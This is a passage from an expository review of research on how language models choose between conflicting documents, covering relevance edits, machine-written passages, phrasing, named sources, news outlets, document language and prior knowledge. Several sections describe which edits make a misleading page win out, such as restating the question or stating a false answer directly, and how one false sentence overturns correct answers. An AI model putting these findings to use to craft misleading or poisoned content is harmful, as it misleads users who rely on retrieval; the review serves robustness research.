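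The rate also depends on the question. If a model leans towards "Yes" on aspartame, every "Yes" paragraph will do well, however its author wrote it. Wan and colleagues therefore selected equal numbers of convincing and unconvincing paragraphs for each answer to each question, and then looked for features that separated them. They calculated six:

- readability, from the length of words and sentences
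- the number of different words
- how positive the tone was
- perplexity, a measure of how predictable the text is to a language model
- the longest run of words shared with the question
- similarity in meaning to the question, as scored by a search model

Similarity to the question correlated strongly with the win rate in four of the five models. The exception was GPT-4, but its balanced sample had only 38 paragraphs, against 242 to 334 for the others, so a real correlation could easily have gone unnoticed. Shared words correlated more weakly with the win rate, and readability and vocabulary did not correlate with it in any model. Tone and perplexity had small correlations that varied between models.

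Wan and colleagues had models rate the credibility of single paragraphs from one to five, and the ratings had little relation to which paragraphs the models followed when two conflicted. Asking a model directly therefore can't replace measuring which paragraphs it follows. A model could rate a paragraph as credible and still answer from another that addresses the question more directly.

### Ten edits to the same paragraph

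Relevant pages may also contain better evidence, so a correlation can't show that relevance causes the wins. Wan and colleagues therefore edited the "Yes" paragraphs and measured how the win rates changed. Claude Instant, an Anthropic model, made most of the edits. As a control, the researchers added only "Thanks for reading!" to the end of a paragraph.

Four edits were aimed at relevance and six at style. The last column gives the average length of the longest run of words that the edited paragraph shared with the question.

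| Edit | Aim | Longest shared run |
|---|---|---|
| Add a line stating which question the text is about | Relevance | 6.89 |
| Rewrite to emphasise the question | Relevance | 5.08 |
| Add one sentence that makes the answer obvious | Relevance | 3.64 |
| Add sentences with keywords from the question | Relevance | 2.47 |
| Add six sentences on the general topic | Style | 2.46 |
| Add a fake author's name and phone number | Style | 2.41 |
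| Add scientific references | Style | 2.38 |
| Rewrite to sound more confident | Style | 2.17 |
| Rewrite to sound more objective | Style | 2.15 |
| Rewrite in technical language | Style | 1.97 |

The relevance edits raised the win rate substantially compared with the control, while the style edits had no effect or lowered it. Even the line naming the question helped, though it contains no evidence for either answer. Scientific references and a neutral tone, which people tend to treat as signs of credibility, did not help.

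The style result is less certain than the relevance result because some style edits changed more than style. Adding fake contact details left the original text intact, so that version's overlap with the question, 2.41, is roughly what the paragraphs had originally. All three style rewrites had less overlap because they removed some of the question's words. If models favor paragraphs that contain those words, losing them could have hidden a benefit from the new tone.

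Rewriting can also weaken the claim. In one paragraph about landlines, "probably more secure than a cell phone" becomes "may offer more secure communication" in the objective version. A model that is less likely to adopt the second version's position is responding to a weaker claim. The added references are a separate problem because Claude Instant supplied them on request and they add no new findings.

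The edit that adds one sentence also changes more than relevance. When the question is whether bottled water takes more water to produce than the bottle holds, the added sentence is a direct statement that it does. A model instructed to answer only from the text has good reason to use that statement.

All five models, including LLaMA-2 Chat and GPT-4, date from 2023. Naphade tested newer models, including Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, and used paraphrased documents to study repetition, but did not test edits such as added references or a changed tone. Repeating the ten edits on current models, with overlap and strength of claim held constant in the style rewrites, would show whether they still give references and tone so little weight.

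### Machine-written passages

If models favor the document more relevant to the question, they should often favor text written for that question, such as a passage generated by a language model. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024) compared generated passages with passages retrieved from Wikipedia. For each question from Natural Questions or TriviaQA (a set of trivia questions), a model wrote a background passage of about 100 words, on average within 3% of the retrieved passage's length. The researchers then asked the model to answer from each passage alone, and kept the questions for which exactly one passage led to the right answer.

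Given a retrieved passage and a generated passage that contradicted each other, GPT-4 correctly answered 17.69% of questions from Natural Questions when only the retrieved passage was right, and 91.34% when only the generated passage was right. It had answered every question in the first group correctly from the retrieved passage alone. GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models also did better when the generated passage was right.

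There is some reason to favour the generated passage. In these conflicts, GPT-4's generated passage was correct 1,120 times and the retrieved passage 763 times, so always following the generated passage would have been right 59% of the time. GPT-4 was right about 62% of the time when given both passages, so reading both gave it almost no advantage over that rule.

Position contributed little. The researchers summarised each model's preference as

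DiffGR = (g − r) / (g + r)

where g is the share of answers that match the generated passage and r the share that match the retrieved one. A score of 1 means that the model always followed the generated passage, and −1 that it always followed the retrieved one. On the questions where the generated passage was wrong, GPT-3.5 scored 0.699 with that passage first and 0.665 with it second. On TriviaQA the difference was larger, 0.682 against 0.556, but GPT-3.5 still followed the wrong generated passage more than three times as often as the right retrieved one.

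The researchers tested three explanations for the preference. Agreement with the model's memory was not the main one, since the preference remained when they kept only questions where the model's own answer differed from both passages.

Similarity to the question was a better predictor of which passage the models preferred. On the TriviaQA items where the generated passage was wrong, its word overlap with the question was about twice that of the retrieved passage (0.37 against 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1). When the researchers sorted the questions into five groups by the size of this gap, the preference for the generated passage generally grew with the gap. This is only a correlation. They tried to vary similarity directly but struggled to get a model to write a passage that answered the question without resembling it.

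To test completeness, the researchers compared three versions of the generated passage, matched for length and similarity. One was a whole passage written to the required length. The other two were cut from a longer text, one at the end of a sentence and the other in the middle of one. The generated passage was wrong in every case. The table shows the DiffGR scores converted into the share of answers that followed the generated passage, out of those that followed either passage.

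| Generated passage | GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | Llama2-13B, Natural Questions | GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | Llama2-13B, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | 88% | 80% | 82% | 81% |
| Cut at the end of a sentence | 74% | 63% | 79% | 64% |
| Cut in mid-sentence | 74% | 61% | 78% | 64% |

Cutting the text short reduced the models' preference for it over retrieved passages, by 17 points for Llama2-13B and by 3 to 14 points for GPT-3.5. Ending it mid-sentence made almost no further difference. The models still preferred these incomplete passages to the retrieved ones, so completeness explains only part of the preference.

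The researchers' example suggests that part of the advantage of a complete passage could be that it repeats its answer. The question is what the Allies in the First World War called the line that the Germans called the Siegfried Line, and the correct answer is the Hindenburg Line. The complete generated passage says at the start, and again in its last sentence, that the Allies called it the Westwall. The cut versions make the claim only once and end partway through a description of bunkers and tank traps.

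The retrieved passage in that example gives the right answer less directly. It introduces two different Siegfried Lines and says the British used the name Hindenburg Line, which the other Allies later adopted. A reader has to connect these statements, while the generated passage repeats the question's wording and puts the false name beside it.

### Whether fluency itself persuades

It would be easy to conclude from these results that models trust smooth prose. Fluency has a stricter meaning, though, which is how predictable a text is to a language model. The usual measure is perplexity:

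perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens))

The sum runs over the n tokens of the text, and p is the probability that the model gave to each token before seeing it. If the geometric mean of these probabilities is 0.1, perplexity is 10, and if it is 0.05, perplexity is 20. Lower perplexity means more predictable text.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of perplexity. Wan and colleagues came closest, and found that LLaMA-2 Chat slightly preferred low-perplexity paragraphs. However, they measured perplexity with GPT-2, an older and much smaller model, and text that was predictable to it may not have been equally predictable to LLaMA-2. They also didn't edit paragraphs to change their perplexity. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* did not measure perplexity.

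Two findings count against fluency as the main cause. Passages cut off mid-sentence did about as well as passages that ended cleanly. The stronger evidence is from *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024), which found little preference for machine-written text when the model had paraphrased human-written passages. A model's paraphrase should be at least as predictable to models as the original, so if fluency were persuasive, models should have preferred the paraphrases. GPT did prefer its own text when it wrote passages from a question and its answer, which made them highly relevant, but LLaMA stayed roughly neutral even then.

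That study also set true human-written passages against false machine-written ones, and the models chose the true passage 67–81% of the time. This appears to contradict *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, but the two studies chose their questions differently. In *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, the false passages were the generating model's own mistakes, so the questions were ones it tended to get wrong. A model choosing between a true passage and a deliberately false one can more often rely on what it learned in training.

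Length is another possible confound when machine-written documents run longer than the alternatives. It can't explain the results of *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, which matched lengths, and in ConflictingQA, adding six sentences on the general topic didn't make a paragraph more convincing. Relevance and direct statements of the answer are harder to rule out. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Adversarial and Conflicting Evidence*, a University of Waterloo thesis, found that misleading documents generated from scratch consistently did more damage than existing harmful ones, both on health questions and in checking claims. A document written to mislead on a particular question will naturally address that question and state the false answer plainly, so the gap may have nothing to do with prose quality.

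A proper test of whether fluency itself persuades a model would compare versions of one paragraph that differ only in perplexity, as measured by that model. The versions would have the same length, the same answer sentence and the same number of words in common with the question. Each would be paired with the same contradicting documents, in both orders. If the model chose the more predictable versions more often, fluency itself would be persuasive, and there would be a firmer basis for comparing this effect with the way people mistake ease of reading for truth.

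### Confident, formal and hedged phrasing

Single sentences are easier to control than paragraphs. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, took 3,462 facts and phrased a false version of each in 19 ways, using templates. They put each false statement before a question to Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, and kept only the facts that a model answered correctly without it. After the false statement that London is the capital of France, a model had to say yes to London and no to Paris to count as following it. The context-following rate is then

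CFR = C / (C + M)

where C is the number of answers that follow the statement and M the number that follow the model's memory.

The researchers ranked the 19 phrasings by this rate within each of 16 models and tested whether each phrasing's average rank differed from chance. The table shows some of the results.

| Phrasing | Example | Followed |
|---|---|---|
| Child-directed | "Okay sweetie, so the capital of France is London." | More |
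| Imperative | "Remember that London is the capital of France." | More |
| Formal | "The sovereign capital of the French Republic is London." | More |
| Supposition | "Suppose London is the capital of France." | More |
| Strong certainty | "The capital of France is definitely London." | No clear difference |
| Weak certainty | "The capital of France might be London." | Less |
| Someone's belief | "My brother believes the capital of France is London." | Less |
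| Question | "Isn't London the capital of France?" | Less |

Appeals to authority and emotional appeals also ranked higher than chance, and counterfactuals ranked lower.

Much of this ranking is sensible. A speaker who reports a brother's belief has not vouched for it, and "might" leaves the matter open, so a careful listener would also give these statements less weight. "Suppose" and "remember" work partly as instructions. A model that answers "London" may only be following them, so the rate may measure compliance as well as persuasion. The ranking of the child-directed and formal versions is harder to defend, because they add neither evidence nor a request.

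Hedging made a statement less influential, but adding "definitely" did not reliably make it more influential. ConflictingQA likewise found that rewriting a paragraph to sound more confident didn't raise its win rate. The evidence on formality is less consistent, since formal sentences did better than average while objective and technical rewrites of web paragraphs did not. I would trust the sentence result more on tone itself, because the templates keep the claim the same and the paragraph rewrites did not.

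Du and colleagues' results don't show that a formal page would beat an informal one, because they tested one statement from a user against the model's memory, not two documents against each other. Their significance test compares ranks, so it shows that a phrasing was consistently more effective but not by how much.

### Strong and weak evidence from different sources

Tone should matter less than the quality of the evidence. *Confident but Conflicted* (Qi and Lerman, 2026) varied both evidence quality and the standing of the source. A model first rated its agreement with a health claim on a seven-point scale, then wrote a counter-claim to its own position. The researchers showed it this counter-claim with one of four sources and one of four descriptions of evidence, and asked for a new rating. The sources ranged from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization. The evidence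 ranged from a pilot study of 24 people with no control group to a replicated randomised trial of 8,200 people.

Their measure, trust elasticity, borrows from the economist's price elasticity, which describes how strongly demand responds to price:

TE = d · (s₁ − s₀) / (a · e)

Here s₀ and s₁ are the ratings before and after, from 1 to 7, and d is +1 or −1, whichever makes movement towards the counter-claim positive. The source's level a and the evidence level e each run from 1 to 4. A positive score means persuasion, one near zero means no movement, and a negative one means the model moved further from the counter-claim, which the researchers call backfire.

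Because of the division, a model that moves two points scores 2 if the source is the Reddit user with the pilot study, but 0.125 if it is the WHO with the randomised trial. A high score therefore means that the model moved on weak grounds, but a low score can mean either that it hardly moved or that it moved on strong grounds.

Grok-3's average score was 0.54 on the claim that a ketogenic diet makes strict calorie counting largely obsolete. A shift of exactly two points in all 16 combinations gives that average, and the scores for the Reddit user (2.00, 1.00, 0.67 and 0.50 as the evidence improves) each correspond to a two-point shift. Grok-3 seems to have moved as far for the weakest combination as for the strongest. The falling scores therefore show indifference to the quality of the evidence, although they look like declining sensitivity.

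Qi and Lerman conclude that all four models were nearly immune on clearly false claims, such as one that 5G signals sever bonds in human DNA. Average scores on these claims ranged from 0.02 for Qwen3.5-9B to 0.26 for Llama-3.3-70B. But their appendix shows that ratings of these claims moved further as the source's standing rose, by one to two points when the source was the WHO. The formula divides these moves by at least 4, so a two-point move scores 0.5 or less, and part of the immunity comes from the formula.

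The main text and the appendix also give conflicting results for claims that are broadly reasonable but stated in absolute terms, such as that walking 10,000 steps a day has no benefit over walking 7,500. The main text reports persuasion, while the appendix reports backfire that grows with the authority of the source. This is probably because the appendix uses the raw change in rating. If a model initially agrees with a claim, a falling rating means it has moved towards the counter-claim, which the researchers define as persuasion.

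The descriptions of evidence also limit what the experiment can show about evidence quality. They are templates, and the strongest one describes "a direct causal link" between two things without giving its direction. For the claim about stretching before exercise, the link is between stretching and "athletic performance and injury incidence". This fits the original claim, that stretching doesn't help and may raise the risk of injury, and a counter-claim that stretching improves performance equally well, so a model would be right to ignore it.

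Qi and Lerman tested a single challenge to the model's earlier answer, and each model wrote the counter-claims it faced, so differences between models may partly reflect differences in those counter-claims. To test how a model weighs evidence between documents, an experimenter could cite a large trial on one page and a pilot study on the other, state the direction of each finding, and then swap the studies between the pages.

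## The named source and the language of a document

Two documents can make the same claim equally clearly but differ in publisher and language. Either cue can be evidence. For example, a civil registry probably has a better record of someone's birthday than an anonymous user does. Researchers measure how much weight models give these cues by changing the name or the language while keeping the claims the same.

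### The source preference score

One of the prompts that Schuster and colleagues print contains two tables about a fictional woman, Sarah Kim. The tables match except for her date of birth, which is October 15, 1986 in one and August 14, 1987 in the other. The researchers run each conflict in two versions. In version C, neither table has a source. In version C′, each table's header names one, such as the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights for the 1986 date and a social media user for the 1987 date.

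The test is a forced choice between "A" and "B", and the score is the change in the rescaled probability of "A" when the sources are named:

SP = P(A | C′) − P(A | C)

Here A is the answer in the first source's table. A positive score means that the first source's name helped its answer more than the second source's name helped the other answer. The researchers repeat the calculation with the tables in reverse order and average the scores over all the conflicts.

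In a made-up case where neither table has a source, the model gives "A" a probability of 0.48 and "B" 0.32. The 1986 date's share of the total is therefore 0.48 / 0.80, or 0.60. The table shows the rest of the calculation.

| Order of the tables | 1986 date, no sources | 1986 date, sources named | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry's table first | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| Registry's table second | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
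| Average | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.14 |

Without named sources, this model tends to favour whichever table comes first. Naming the sources adds an average preference of 14 percentage points for the registry over the user. Subtracting the result without sources would also remove any preference for the date itself.

A strong bias towards one position can hide a source preference, because probabilities close to 0 or 1 are hard to move. Across the 13 models, those with more position bias tended to show weaker source preferences (rank correlation −0.4). Schuster and colleagues conclude that the true preferences may be stronger than the scores indicate.

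### Which sources models prefer

The researchers invented names for four types of source: government agencies, newspapers, individual people and social media users. Every model's preferences were consistent, so a model that preferred governments to newspapers and newspapers to people also preferred governments to people. Across models, government agencies ranked first overall and newspapers second, ahead of people and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between the models' rankings from 0 (none) to 1 (identical), was 0.74.

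The overall order of the ranking stayed the same when the researchers used different answer tokens, reworded the instruction, or removed its mention of sources. W ranged from 0.71 to 0.83.

A model can rank sources consistently even when its preferences between them are small. Gemma-3-4B preferred a government table by 29.6 points over one marked "No source available", but by only 3.4 points over a social media user's table. For this model, having any named source mattered far more than which source it was. The notice may explain part of that gap. Without it, almost all models still preferred institutions to the unsourced table, but less strongly, and naming a person or user had mixed effects. Other cues can also outweigh the source, and a second copy of the user's table was enough to overturn the ranking.

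All the models also tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers. To check whether the models were just favouring the larger number, the researchers relabelled the newspapers' circulation figures as article IDs, and the preference disappeared.

Details about the person named as the source had only weak effects. Most models slightly favoured women, older people and people with academic titles. They also slightly favoured newspapers from the same place as the subject of the table.

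### Real news outlets

Invented names have no reputation, but real outlets do, and models learn about them in training. Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, tested how outlet names affect the citations in a model's answers. They collected 1,340 pairs of news articles from 2024. Each pair covered one event and had one article from the left and one from the right, according to AllSides, a website that rates the political leaning of news outlets. Models answered a question about the event from both articles, in both orders, and cited what they used. The researchers then calculated a citation preference index:

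CPI = (L − R) / (L + R) × 100%

L is the number of citations of left-leaning articles and R is the number of citations of right-leaning ones. All five models had a positive index, from 4.97 for Qwen2.5-7B to 10.64 for Qwen2.5-14B, which shows a consistent but modest slant to the left. An index of 10.64 means that about 55 of every 100 citations went to the left-leaning article.

Most of the slant came from the outlets' names. Removing the names lowered the index substantially, although a slight lean to the left remained. Swapping the names, so that each article carried the other outlet's label, almost reversed the slant. Six search algorithms that ranked the same articles had indexes close to zero, and the swap changed them little.

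Dai and colleagues also asked models to classify the articles' political leaning. GPT-4o was right 64% of the time from the text alone and 99.8% of the time from the outlet's name alone. The 99.8% figure is high partly because the AllSides ratings apply to outlets rather than individual articles. The 64% figure is more informative, because a model that can hardly detect an article's politics from its text is unlikely to favour one side for its politics.

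Two other studies found that models treat news outlets differently. *Measuring and Mitigating Media Outlet Name Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports biases that follow outlets' known political leanings and vary with model family and size. *How LLMs Fail to Support Fact-Checking* (2025) found that models mostly cited the Washington Post, the New York Times and CNN, and rarely Fox News or the New York Post. This slant was clear in ChatGPT and Claude. It was less obvious in Gemini, but that result means little because 99.4% of Gemini's citations fell outside the ten outlets the researchers had selected.

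Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, studied models acting as agents that select information for a user. They gave 12 models two versions of the same news story, labelled with different outlets, and asked which had the higher journalistic standards. Because the versions had equivalent content and their order was balanced, a consistent choice had to come from the label. Several models strongly preferred some outlets, and their rankings of outlets were similar.

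The same study then gave the models real articles from the left, centre and right about 3,855 events. Hiding the outlets' names or swapping them between articles clearly changed which articles the models selected. Most of the larger models favoured articles labelled as coming from left-leaning or centrist outlets, even when the articles came from right-leaning ones.

One possible cause is that training text often praises some outlets' journalism. Khan and colleagues counted how often outlets' names appeared with the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten large collections of training text. The counts did not explain the rankings. Fox News had a high count and a low rank, while CNN and the BBC had low counts and high ranks. These counts don't separate praise from criticism, so the explanation remains possible.

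Neither Dai and colleagues nor Khan and colleagues selected articles that contradict each other. Their results show that an outlet's name influences which of two compatible documents a model uses. The name might have less influence in a factual dispute, where the model may have learned the right answer, or more influence if the model has no other basis for choosing.

### Asking a model which source it trusts

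Asking a model which source is more credible is simpler than running a conflict test, but it can give the opposite result. Schuster and colleagues asked models questions such as "Who do you consider more trustworthy?" without showing them any tables. They compared the answers with the models' preferences in the conflict test for 15 pairings of sources and 13 models, or 195 cases. In 139 cases, the stated preference favored the same source and was significantly stronger. In 38 cases, about one in five, it favored the other source. Llama-3.1-70B, for example, followed younger people over older ones in the conflict test but rated older people as more credible.

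The reversals tended to occur where a model had behaved differently from the others. Agreement between models (W) rose from 0.59 in the conflict test to 0.77 in the stated judgements. An audit based only on stated judgements would therefore make models look more alike, and usually more decided, than they are when they answer from documents.

Khan and colleagues found similar gaps. GPT-4.1-Mini seemed to favour news sources with fewer followers when asked directly, but gave more weight to those with more followers when choosing between stories. Models also often treated an outlet differently depending on whether its age was given in years or as a founding year.

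### When a source label deserves weight

A source's name is evidence to the extent that the source is more often right than its rival. Suppose that a registry is right 95% of the time and a social media user 60%, that their errors are independent, and that the only two possible dates are equally likely at first. If they disagree, the probability that the registry's date is right is 0.38 / (0.38 + 0.03), or 93%. If the registry is right only 70% of the time, the probability falls to 61%. The 14-point shift in the made-up example would be much too small in the first case and slightly too large in the second.

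An experiment with fictional sources can't show which case applies. The Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights has no record of accuracy, and neither of Sarah Kim's birth dates is true, so the experiment can measure a model's preference but not whether that preference is correct. Schuster and colleagues say they describe the ranking without recommending it. They generally regard trust in institutions as good, but note that outside interests can capture an institution and that marginalised individuals are sometimes more credible than the official account.

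A source's expertise also depends on the subject. Schuster and colleagues mention a 1951 study by Hovland and Weiss in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, the reverse of the models' usual preference for newspapers over individuals. In their own tables, a civil registry should have good information about a date of birth but not necessarily about eye colour or political affiliation, and the score averages over these attributes. Comparing the scores for each attribute would show whether models trust a registry only on matters it records.

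Khan and colleagues found evidence that models consider a paper's subject when judging its source. When models chose between versions of a research paper labelled with different journals or conferences, they chose the version labelled *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for medical papers and 19% for computer vision papers. This is sensible, since a medical journal's reputation is little evidence of its standards in computer vision.

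Models can also fail to recognise a source. GPT-4.1-Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name but only 53% under its X handle, @apfactcheck. A model could therefore choose an impostor with a similar name more often than the real organisation under an unfamiliar handle. Anyone who writes a web page can name a false source on it, so a source label deserves weight only if the retrieval system has checked where the document came from.

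To test whether models weigh sources sensibly, an experimenter could state a track record for each fictional source, such as 19 correct reports out of 20, and vary it. The experimenter could then compare the probability the model gives each answer with the probability the records imply.

### Two sentences that swap languages

To test the effect of language, Östling and Kurfalı ran their conflicts in pairs. Each text mixed two of five languages: Chinese, English, German, Russian and Turkish. In one version of the Cinderfax conflict, the sentence naming Delcroft is in English and the one naming Ashwren is in Chinese. In the other version, the two sentences swap languages, as do the articles that contain them, and everything else stays the same.

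If a model answers Ashwren to the first version and Delcroft to the second, it has followed the Chinese sentence both times, which counts as a win for Chinese, and the opposite pattern counts as a win for English. If it gives the same name both times, something other than language decided the answer, so the researchers set those cases aside, along with cases in which the model found neither name.

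They then apply a binomial test to the remaining cases. If a model had no preference between two languages, each should win about half the time. In texts of 25,000 words, GPT-5-mini followed English over Russian 93 times and Russian over English 4 times, which would almost never happen by chance. Between Chinese and Turkish, the count was 21 to 26, which is consistent with no preference. The test probably overstates the certainty somewhat, because it treats the cases as independent although they reuse the same four topics and three surnames.

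Östling and Kurfalı conclude that factors other than language decided at least 90% of answers, but they compare the 97 English–Russian cases with a maximum of 1,200, which is the number of comparisons for all ten language pairs together. Four topics, six ordered pairs of surnames and five prompt languages make 120 comparisons for each language pair, so GPT-5-mini's answer followed the language in 97 of 120 English–Russian comparisons, or 81%. Over all ten pairs at this length, the share was 54% for GPT-5.2 and 10% for Yi-1.5-9B, which often found neither name. Some of these cases will be random changes, but language mattered much more than they concluded.

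### Which languages win

The researchers combined the results from the 12 models by fitting a statistical model that estimates how often one language beats another when language decides the answer. The table converts their estimates into percentages. Each range has a 95% probability of containing the true value, according to the statistical model.

| Comparison | Texts of 1,000 words | Texts of 25,000 words |
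|---|---|---|
| Chinese beats Russian | 93–98% | 93–98% |
| English beats Russian | 94–98% | 88–97% |
| Chinese beats English | 34–65% | 49–78% |
| Chinese beats German | 43–74% | 53–82% |
| Chinese beats Turkish | 47–76% | 43–76% |

The models strongly preferred every other language to Russian at every text length. The preference for Chinese is much less certain. It appears mainly in the longest texts, and even there the ranges for English and Turkish include 50%. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini instead favoured English over Chinese, by 72 to 5 and 51 to 5.

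The cause of the bias against Russian is unknown. The models had no similar trouble finding names in texts entirely in Russian. An unfamiliar alphabet is an unlikely explanation, since Chinese does not use Latin letters either. The amount of training data also can't be the whole explanation, because Turkish often beat English. Translation might contribute, because the researchers used Google Translate to convert the articles from English into the other languages. Spelling might also contribute, since the printed Chinese example keeps the singer's name in Latin letters, and a model answering in English could copy that name more easily than one in Cyrillic. Repeating the test with articles originally written in Russian, and with names in both alphabets, would check these possibilities.

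Many models also favoured the language of the question. For texts of 25,000 words, the table shows how often models chose a sentence in each language when the question was in the same language and when it was in one of the other four. The second figure in each pair is a simple average over those four languages, calculated here from the study's results.

| Language of the sentence | Command R7B, same language | Command R7B, other languages | GPT-5.2, same language | GPT-5.2, other languages |
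|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 97% | 37% | 69% | 25% |
| German | 77% | 41% | 82% | 58% |
| English | 100% | 49% | 97% | 89% |
| Russian | 100% | 19% | 67% | 14% |
| Turkish | 86% | 50% | 70% | 24% |

Command R7B, a model from the Canadian company Cohere, preferred documents in the question's language, but these preferences cancelled out, so on average it showed little preference for any language. GPT-5.2 favoured English whatever the language of the question. When the question was in Russian, both models chose the Russian document in most comparisons that included one.

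Someone who asks in Turkish may well want Turkish sources, which is a reason to cite a Turkish page but not to believe it. Language can be indirect evidence, for instance when a local newspaper is closer to an event than the foreign press. It gave no evidence in this experiment because the researchers had translated the same sentences about invented people into every language.

### Models trained in China and elsewhere

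Three of the 12 models came from China (Qwen3-4B, GLM-4-9B and Yi-1.5-9B), and the other nine from the United States, Canada and France. Both groups disfavoured Russian and leaned towards Chinese, and the Chinese models did both more strongly. The groups differed most clearly on English. In the longest texts, the Chinese models chose Chinese over English in an estimated 80% of cases decided by language, compared with 57% for the others.

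Östling and Kurfalı see some evidence that models favour the main language of the place where they were trained. But several models from outside China also preferred Chinese to English, including Llama-3.1-8B (48 to 7) and GPT-5-nano (54 to 11). The non-Chinese group's average preference for Chinese is lower largely because GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini strongly preferred English. All three Chinese models are small, with 4 to 9 billion parameters, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of a model's origin from that of its size.

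## Agreement with what the model already believes

A document's publisher and language are visible on the page, but its agreement with the model's prior answer depends on the model. The same page can therefore have the advantage of agreement with one model but not another.

A model often abandons a correct answer when the prompt contains a single document that opposes its knowledge, but it tends to return to its prior answer when the prompt also contains a document supporting that answer. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* calls the second tendency confirmation bias, which means giving evidence more weight because it agrees with the prior answer. Bayes' rule explains most of the apparent contradiction between these findings and shows that siding with the prior answer is not necessarily a bias.

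### A single contrary document

In the health test by Han and colleagues, six open models averaged 82.4% accuracy without documents and 42.5% when they saw only the page supporting the wrong answer, so on average that page overturned at least 48% of their right answers. The models' confidence did not help identify the wrong answers. With only that page in the prompt, a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one 48% of the time, which is no better than chance.

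In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested what makes a model accept a document's answer over its own. They collected 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, each with a page that contained the answer. They altered the answer in the page by varying amounts and asked six models each question with and without the page. The table covers conflicts in which only the model's own answer was right and those in which only the page's answer was right.

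| Model | Only the model was right: kept its answer | Only the model was right: took the page's answer | Only the page was right: took the page's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8% | 49.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 84.1% |
| Llama-3 | 20.8% | 52.9% | 79.3% |

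In the remaining cases the model gave some other answer. Claude Opus and GPT-4o accepted a correct page equally often, but Claude Opus accepted a wrong one about half as often. A model that distrusted all documents would also have accepted fewer correct pages, so Claude Opus seems to have been better at telling when a page was wrong.

All the models were less likely to adopt an answer the further it was from the truth. The researchers multiplied correct numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10 and shifted correct years by up to a century. Their changes to names ranged from slight (Bob Green to Rob Greene) to absurd (Bob Green to Blob Lawnface).

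Models also adopted the document's answer less often when they were more confident in their own, though on some subjects the effect was small. Wu, Wu and Zou measured confidence by the probability the model gave to the tokens of its prior answer, which was possible for three of the six models. Across subjects, the slope of the adoption rate against this probability ranged from −0.1 to −0.45. If the probability rises from 0.2 to 0.9, adoption falls by about 32 percentage points at the steepest slope and by 7 at the shallowest.

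These models date from 2024, and newer ones change their answers on much weaker evidence. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put one false sentence, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter", before each of 450 questions from PopQA. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the false answer 98–99% of the time. They had often been wrong without the sentence, so not every change made them less accurate. But when the prompt also reminded them of their earlier answer, they switched to the false one in 93–98% of the cases where they had been right.

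The models could still produce the right answers. When Jeripity Venkata told them to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, the three models followed the false sentence in only 6–12% of cases. Llama 4 Maverick still followed it 51% of the time and DeepSeek V3 71%. By default, the leading models seem to answer from a sentence supplied with a question. Telling models to rely only on a passage can fail too. Sun and colleagues found that models given this instruction still did worse when the passage contradicted their knowledge.

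Permitting a model to use its own knowledge may not be enough for it to answer correctly when its documents are wrong. Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, built a test from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They kept each question but replaced the facts leading to its answer with copies that led to a wrong one. On questions that the models answered correctly without documents, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B was right with only 8.2% of the wrong contexts and Llama-3.1-8B with 12.0%, although the prompt allowed them to use their own knowledge.

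Llama still answered correctly in about 12% of these cases and gave a wrong answer in 19.9%, so it must have declined to answer in about 68%. The wrong context mostly stopped Llama from answering questions it could otherwise answer correctly, rather than leading it to adopt the false answer.

*Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) reports that recent models most often followed a document that contradicted their own answer, without acknowledging the conflict. GPT and Claude models kept their own answers most often, and Gemini behaved more like the open-weight models. In every model, responses that mentioned the conflict were more likely to keep the prior answer.

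### One document on each side

The claim that models side with their prior answer comes mainly from *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*. Each model saw a background passage it had written and an opposing one written by ChatGPT, in random order. The researchers scored the choices with the memorization ratio, the share of prior answers among all prior and opposing answers. In one run that also included an irrelevant passage, ChatGPT chose its prior answer 46.7% of the time and the opposing one 49.7%, a ratio of 46.7 / 96.4, or 48%.

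When both passages opposed the prior answer, the eight models' ratios on PopQA were between 1.7% and 15.8%. With one passage on each side, the ratios rose to 43.0–65.4% on PopQA and were 50.0–87.0% on the true-or-false questions of StrategyQA. The researchers describe this as a strong confirmation bias, but on PopQA both ChatGPT and Vicuna-7B followed the opposing passage more often than the one that supported their prior answer.

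The ratio also rose with the popularity of the subject, which PopQA measures by monthly Wikipedia page views. For the most popular subjects, GPT-4's ratio reached 80%. A high ratio does not mean high accuracy, because the researchers kept questions that the models had answered wrongly. Before filtering, GPT-4 had answered 48.7% of PopQA questions wrongly.

ConflictBank is a collection of 533,000 claims paired with evidence. According to a summary in *MillStone* (2025), models tested on it in 2024 were highly receptive to outside evidence but preferred evidence that agreed with their beliefs.

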